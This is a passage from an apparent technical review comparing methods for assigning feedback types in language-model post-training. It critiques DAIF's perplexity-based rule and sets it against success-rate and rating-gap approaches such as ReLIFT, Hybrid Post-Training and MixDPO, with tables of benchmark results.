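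The opposite problem occurred with conversations. When feedback was assigned in the order preference, refinement, critique, 93% of conversations got preferences or refinements, and the model trained with PPO scored 0.482 on conversations. Training on preferences alone gave 0.799, and training on refinements alone gave 0.792.

So the feedback on one task seems to have large effects on the others, or else the results vary a lot between training runs. A model trained only on refinements may learn to imitate GPT-3.5's style, and other kinds of pair may prevent this. In that case, the benefit would come from the mixture as a whole, not from matching each prompt to its best type. Repeating each run a few times would show how much of this is chance.

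### Perplexity, task and difficulty

Yu and colleagues also kept the proposed order but changed how they divided the prompts. The "by task" version used critiques for all conversations, refinements for all questions and preferences for all summaries.

| How the prompts were divided | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| By perplexity across all prompts (DAIF) | 0.836 | 1.010 |
| By task | 0.775 | 0.872 |
| By perplexity within each task | 0.754 | 0.847 |
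| By OpenAssist's score for the first answer | 0.769 | 0.972 |
| At random | 0.695 | 0.724 |

Dividing the prompts by perplexity within each task best isolates the effect of perplexity, because every task then gets the three types of feedback in equal shares. This beat random assignment by 0.059 with PPO and 0.123 with DPO, so perplexity seems useful even when it can't serve as a proxy for the task. Dividing by task alone beat random assignment by slightly more, 0.080 with PPO and 0.148 with DPO.

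These two leads add up to 0.139 and 0.271, close to DAIF's total lead over random assignment (0.141 and 0.286). The match may be luck, since each score comes from one run, but it fits the idea that perplexity works partly by identifying the task and partly by identifying something about the individual prompt.

Yu and colleagues go further and conclude that uncertainty is a more reliable basis than task for assigning feedback, and that developers needn't consider the task at all. The comparison doesn't support this, because perplexity put nearly all the summaries in the hard group and most of the conversations in the easy one, so dividing by perplexity already includes much of the information about the task. When they removed that information, the result fell below that of the version that used only the task.

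It is also unclear whether the remaining benefit has to do with difficulty. The preprint compares perplexity to the uncertainty that people express about hard exam questions, but a model can be confident and wrong. For example, a model might give a high probability to every token of the claim that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, because the misconception is common. The rule would then classify the prompt as easy and have the model correct itself with the help of a critique.

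A model can also be unsure about an easy prompt that has many good answers. One of the preprint's two hard examples asks for advice on reducing medical costs. Vicuna replied by offering to help and asking about the user's situation. That may be less useful than Vicuna-13B's list of suggestions, but it hardly shows that the problem is beyond the model's abilities. Vicuna could have begun its reply in many other reasonable ways, and each takes some probability away from the one it chose.

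Answer length may add to this. Suppose ten openings are equally good, so a model gives the first token of an answer a probability of 0.1, and it gives every later token 0.95. The perplexity is 1.18 if the answer has 20 tokens and 1.06 if it has 200. The uncertainty about how to begin is the same in both cases, but perplexity averages it over more tokens in the longer answer. Summaries are short, which may be one reason so many counted as hard.

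Two measures of quality ranked the tasks in the opposite order from perplexity. On the test prompts, GPT-4 gave Vicuna's summaries the highest average rating (3.34) and its conversations the lowest (3.08). OpenAssist also scored the summaries highest (0.526) and the conversations lowest (0.355). By these measures, summarisation was the easiest of the three tasks for Vicuna and conversation the hardest.

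That makes the result for dividing prompts by OpenAssist's score somewhat surprising. This version counted a prompt as hard if Vicuna's first answer scored badly. The resulting groups were probably quite different, yet with DPO it came within 0.038 of DAIF. If two measures of difficulty that group prompts differently work almost equally well, it is hard to attribute their success to difficulty. With PPO, however, the gap was larger, at 0.067.

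The size of the groups is also hard to connect to the learning theory. Whether a student can solve a problem with help depends on the student and the problem, but under DAIF's rule a prompt's group also depends on the other prompts in the dataset, since each group gets a third of them. If a developer doubled the dataset by adding 30,000 prompts with lower perplexity than any already in it, every prompt in the old medium group would move to the hard group and get a preference instead of a refinement, even though neither the model nor those prompts had changed.

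The tests of other shares also don't give an absolute level of perplexity at which another developer should switch from one type of feedback to the next. Changing the shares in effect moves the boundaries between the groups, and giving refinements to about a third of the prompts came closest to the best result.

The journal's perplexity formula is missing a minus sign. The 2023 preprint gives the formula twice, as a product of probabilities and in an equivalent form with logarithms, and the sign is missing there too. The journal's typesetting therefore can't have caused the error, but a mistake in the write-up is still more likely than code that reversed the groups.

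### One reward model in two roles

OpenAssist is used in both the information-gain calculation and the final scoring, which creates a risk of circularity. The formula tends to favour pairs whose answers OpenAssist scores far apart, and a model trained on such pairs will probably learn to write answers that OpenAssist scores highly, even if OpenAssist is a poor judge.

The assignment came before the calculation, and there is another reason to think that circularity didn't decide the outcome. Yu and colleagues also divided the prompts by OpenAssist's scores, which gave OpenAssist an even more direct role, but that version still did worse on OpenAssist's scale than the version that used perplexity.

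GPT-4 also rated DAIF above random assignment, by 0.27 points with PPO and 0.47 with DPO, so the evidence for that advantage doesn't depend on OpenAssist alone. However, Yu and colleagues report no GPT-4 ratings for the other five assignments or the other ways of dividing the prompts, and the human judges didn't compare these either. Only OpenAssist's scores therefore support the claims that this order is best and that dividing prompts by perplexity works better than dividing them by task.

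GPT-4 would probably also have ranked the proposed assignment above the runner-up. In the main experiment, its ranking of the models' average results differed from OpenAssist's only in two neighbouring pairs, which were 0.013 and 0.005 apart on OpenAssist's scale. The proposed assignment's lead over the runner-up was larger, at 0.032 with PPO and 0.120 with DPO. But both judges could share a bias, such as one towards longer answers, and people might see no difference between the two models. Since the runner-up contradicts the learning analogy in all three groups, having people compare its answers with DAIF's on the same 300 prompts would have tested the theory better than comparing DAIF with preferences alone.

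## Evidence for giving hard problems richer feedback

Several groups that train models to reason give only a score on problems the model sometimes solves, and provide worked solutions or critiques only on problems where every attempt fails. Critique-GRPO, for example, uses critiques only when every answer in a group is wrong. This is roughly the opposite of Yu and colleagues' rule, which gives critiques to easy prompts and plain preferences to hard ones.

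Other researchers have found that hard examples can harm preference training, and that models do better when trained on these examples in another form, last, or not at all. Whether this contradicts DAIF depends largely on what each group means by "hard".

### Learning from eight failed attempts

The case for richer feedback on hard problems starts with how GRPO uses the scores of 1 and 0 from an automatic check. What counts in training is each answer's advantage:

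advantage = the answer's score − the group's average score

Standard GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the scores, but some versions leave that step out. Without it, eight attempts give these advantages:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Group average | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
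| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The advantages are also 0 if all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from it.

The model can still learn from a worked solution, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't compare attempts. It pushes up each token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so most of the training goes into the steps the model was missing. A step with p at 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one with p at 0.01 gets 0.99.

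This argument depends on the check being pass or fail. If a reward model gave eight bad answers slightly different scores, their advantages would differ, and the language model could at least learn to write the least bad one. Eight failures also don't prove that the model can't solve a problem, since further attempts might succeed.

### Switching by success rate

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, first measured which problems reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning each help with. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 maths problems, once with reinforcement learning on scores and once with fine-tuning on worked solutions. They then grouped 1,000 other questions by how many of eight attempts the model got right before either kind of training. Reinforcement learning worked better on questions with at least three correct attempts, and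 fine-tuning worked better on those with none. After fine-tuning, the model also failed some questions that it had solved before.

Their method, ReLIFT, combines the two:

1. The model attempts each problem eight times and learns from the scores.
2. If all eight attempts fail, the problem goes into a buffer with a worked solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.
3. Once the buffer holds enough problems for a batch, the model gets one step of fine-tuning on them.

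The averages below cover five maths tests and one general knowledge test. LUFFY, an earlier method, mixes worked solutions into reinforcement learning throughout training.

| Training | Worked solutions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | None | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 46,000 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning | 8,640 | 50.8 |
| LUFFY | 46,000 | 50.9 |
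| ReLIFT | 8,640 | 52.6 |
| ReLIFT with fine-tuning at fixed intervals | As many as ReLIFT | 49.1 |
| ReLIFT with solutions to random problems that it had not failed completely | Set by the number of failures, as in ReLIFT | 45.5 |

The last row most closely parallels DAIF's comparison with random assignment. The solutions came from the same dataset and only the choice of problems changed, yet the score fell 7.1 points, to below that of reinforcement learning alone. So neither the variety of feedback nor the use of DeepSeek-R1 explains ReLIFT's lead.

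ReLIFT also scored 1.8 points higher than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which used the same number of worked solutions and about a fifth more computing time. On three other base models, ReLIFT beat the better of the two methods used alone by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) proposes a similar method, Hybrid Post-Training, which makes the switch separately for each problem. After eight attempts, the model trains either on its scores or on a worked solution, never on both. These averages are for six maths tests:

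| Base model | Fine-tuning only (%) | GRPO only (%) | LUFFY (%) | Hybrid Post-Training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.5 | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.9 | 34.0 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 |

The gains were largest on difficult problems. On MATH-500, which sorts its 500 problems into five difficulty levels, the larger Qwen model solved 58 problems that the GRPO version missed, and missed 15 that the GRPO version solved. At the hardest level the counts were 27 and 8. At the easiest there was no difference, though that level left the least room for improvement.

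The share of problems that needed worked solutions fell as the models improved. The type of feedback a problem gets therefore changes with the model, whereas DAIF fixes each prompt's feedback type before training begins.

It is less clear how often a model should fail before it gets a worked solution. With the smallest model, Hybrid Post-Training averaged 41.9% when it switched to worked solutions only after every attempt failed, 38.7% when it also switched after one success, and 39.0% when it also switched after one or two. For Llama, however, the researchers chose to switch after up to two successes.

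Ma and colleagues' tests suggest that the amount of fine-tuning may matter more than the exact threshold. ReLIFT scored 49.0% on the maths tests when it used only total failures for fine-tuning, in batches of 64 problems. When it also used problems with up to two successes, it scored 40.3% with the same batch size. With batches of 256, which made fine-tuning steps less frequent, it scored 49.1%. The lower scores of Hybrid Post-Training at higher thresholds may likewise come from too much fine-tuning rather than from fine-tuning on the wrong problems.

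According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), reinforcement learning fails when none of the model's attempts are correct, while fine-tuning on demonstrations discourages exploration once the model has become better than the demonstrations.

All of this evidence comes from models of at most eight billion parameters and maths problems with known answers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments amount to distillation, because a stronger model wrote every solution. They expect the method to work with solutions written by people, but they didn't test this.

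### Fine-tuning on near-ties

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar switch for open-ended chat, where a program usually can't check the answer. Its method, MixDPO, treats a comparison pair as harder when the ratings a language model gave the two answers are closer together.

MixDPO treats a pair as hard if its two answers scored less than 0.5 points apart. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs, 7,387 pairs are hard by this definition. MixDPO first trains the model on the other pairs with DPO, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then fine-tunes the model on only the winning answers of the hard pairs.

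DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, the loss improves even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it often occurs when the two answers are similar. Supervised fine-tuning avoids it by training directly on the preferred answer.

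GPT-4.1 judged the results on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length (%) | 9.37 | 14.42 | 5.14 | 7.67 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 16.77 | 36.65 | 4.72 | 6.71 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 20.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.17 | 5.14 | 5.55 |

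The paper claims consistent improvements, but on Arena-Hard the Llama model did worse with MixDPO than with DPO.

A robustness test gives better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that DPO used the hardest pairs and fine-tuning used the next-hardest. Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 14.42% to 8.72%, even though the amounts of DPO and fine-tuning stayed the same.

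The method also depends on keeping the hard group small. Raising the threshold to 1.5 points classified about half of the pairs as hard and lowered the length-adjusted win rate to 3.80%, close to the 3.73% measured before preference training.

However, MixDPO is weak evidence that difficult prompts need more informative feedback, because it collects no new feedback on hard pairs and discards the losing answer. The five hard pairs printed in the paper are all exact ties, so the ratings give no reason to prefer the "winner". In one, the prompt asks for a creative word in place of "INSERT", and both answers choose "INFUSE". They differ only in whether the ideas go "into" or "to" the brainstorming session, so DPO would train the model to prefer one preposition over the other. Fine-tuning does little harm there because either answer is a decent example, which supports changing the loss for near-ties.

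### Leaving hard pairs out or until last

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop hard preference pairs. They count a pair as hard if models trained on similar pairs still rank it wrongly or with little confidence. To find these pairs, they trained models with DPO on one half of the data, measured the loss on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. Different models tended to learn the same pairs late, so this kind of difficulty seems to be partly a property of the pair.

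Training without the hardest half of UltraFeedback's preference pairs raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. On a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share of pairs to keep was about 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that the hardest pairs exceed what a small model can learn.

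Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and saw no improvement, so they doubt that errors are the main cause. But if half of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would still leave half wrong, so the test only rules out that most of them were wrong. When they examined the very hardest pairs, they found some that were probably mislabelled.

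Dropping hard pairs can also weaken a model's skills. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a test of school maths, after ordinary DPO, and 14.5% after training without the hardest half of the pairs. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the loss of maths examples and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

The benefit was smaller when Pang and colleagues tested the same method with a different judge. The method raised Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 16.77% to 30.43%, but the length-adjusted rate was 8.85%, slightly below DPO's 9.37%. Much of the raw gain may therefore come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method tends to favour.

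*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the hard pairs but trains on them last. It builds pairs of known difficulty by prompting a model for a deliberately good answer, a deliberately bad one and ordinary ones. A reward model trains first on good against bad answers, then on pairs with one ordinary answer, and finally on pairs with two ordinary answers. Only the last group needs another language model to judge which answer is better. In a preliminary test, such a judge was less accurate on pairs that human annotators had been unsure about.

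After PPO training against these reward models, GPT-4o compared the answers of Gemma-1-2B, a small open model, with those it gave before training:

| Pairs used for the reward model | Harmlessness, win rate (%) | Helpfulness, win rate (%) | Summaries, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, unsorted | 83 | 86 | 80 |
| Ordinary answers, easiest first | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Constructed pairs, easiest first | 92 | 93 | 88 |

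Sorting helped on all three tasks, and the constructed pairs helped a little more. But Gao and colleagues found that the order of the pairs made little difference once they had removed the hard ones. Both results could hold if easy pairs mainly help by preparing a model for noisier ones. The difference could also come from the training method, since Gao and colleagues used DPO and Lin and colleagues used a separate reward model.

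### One prompt, three levels of difficulty

These methods measure difficulty in four ways:

| Measure | Used in | What counts as hard |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | DAIF | The model gives the tokens of its own answer low probabilities |
| Success rate | ReLIFT, Hybrid Post-Training | The model fails all or nearly all of its attempts |
| Rating gap | MixDPO | The two answers are about equally good |
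| Loss on unseen pairs | *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Models trained on similar pairs still struggle to rank the answers |

Perplexity and success rate describe how a model handles a prompt, while the rating gap and the loss describe a pair of answers. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between the rating gap and the loss, but Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps overlapped heavily between pairs with low and high losses. The choice of measure can affect whether a method works. When Pang and colleagues replaced the rating gap with the gap between a reward model's scores, MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate was 7.05%, below that of DPO.

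Two prompts from the MixDPO paper show how much the measures can differ. In one, the user asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The better answer, that animals have none, got a rating of 10, while the worse one, "around 100", got 2. The other prompt is "Hello! How have you been?", and both answers got 7.

Suppose a small model always answers "around 100", with an average token probability of 0.9. Its greetings are always polite but vary widely in wording, with an average token probability of 0.4. The ratings below come from the dataset, and the other figures follow from these assumptions.

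| | Chloroplasts in hyenas | "Hello! How have you been?" |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | 8 points: easy | 0 points: hard |
| Acceptable attempts out of 8 | 0: hard | 8: easy |
| Perplexity | 1.1: easy | 2.5: hard |
| Training under MixDPO | Preference | Fine-tuning on the "winner" |
| Training when success rate decides | Demonstration | Scores only |
| Feedback under DAIF | Critique | Preference |

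The last row assumes the two perplexities fall in the lowest and highest thirds of the dataset. The hyena question then gets a preference, a demonstration or a critique depending on the method, although the prompt and model are the same.

### Conflict or difference of definition

DAIF and MixDPO may agree more than their rules imply. The preprint's few examples suggest that two answers to a prompt differ more in quality when the model is unsure. If this holds generally, a prompt that counts as hard under DAIF would produce a pair of answers that counts as easy under MixDPO, and both methods would train on a preference.

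DAIF's difficulty groups also had little to do with where Vicuna failed. DAIF classed most conversations as easy and gave them critiques, although Vicuna's answers to them had the lowest ratings of the three tasks. Critiques are one of DAIF's richer types of feedback, so Vicuna's worst-rated task got richer feedback, much as it would under the reasoning methods.

DAIF also differs in its scoring, because it trained on open-ended tasks, where a reward model can rank several bad answers. Eight bad summaries would rarely get identical scores, so the strongest reason for switching to demonstrations, that all the answers score the same, doesn't apply there.

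There is also a case that the conflict is real. In their learning analogy, Yu and colleagues reserve preferences for tasks that are beyond the learner even with help. The reasoning experiments found nearly the reverse, since models learned little from scores on problems they never solved, but demonstrations helped. If "hard" means beyond the model's current ability, as Yu and colleagues' explanation implies, the two recommendations can't both be right for the same problem.

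One of DAIF's own tests suggests that the conflict isn't just about how "hard" is defined. Yu and colleagues also tried counting prompts as hard if Vicuna's first answer scored badly, which is much closer to measuring success rate, and their order still worked almost as well with DPO. Preferences therefore seem to have been useful even for badly answered prompts. However, Yu and colleagues didn't try the reverse order with these groups, so richer feedback might have worked better.

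Results conflict more directly for critiques, which did worst on DAIF's hard prompts but helped Critique-GRPO when every attempt had failed. This may be partly because Critique-GRPO checked the revised answers and gave priority to correct ones, while DAIF counted every rewrite as the winner, including those that barely improved on the original. Critiques are much less risky when failed revisions aren't treated as good answers.

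In DAIF, the closest thing to demonstrations was refinements from GPT-3.5, which did about as well as preferences on hard prompts. DAIF's results are therefore weak evidence against giving such prompts richer feedback, and differences in definition probably explain most of the apparent disagreement.

An experiment on problems with known answers could settle the rest. Researchers could sort the problems into four groups by whether the model's perplexity is high or low and whether it ever solves them. In each group, they could train on preferences for a random half of the problems and on worked solutions for the other half. If worked solutions did better in both groups of problems the model never solves, DAIF's explanation for its rule would be wrong. If preferences did better on the high-perplexity problems it never solves, the conflict would be real, and success rate alone would be a poor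 guide to which feedback to use.
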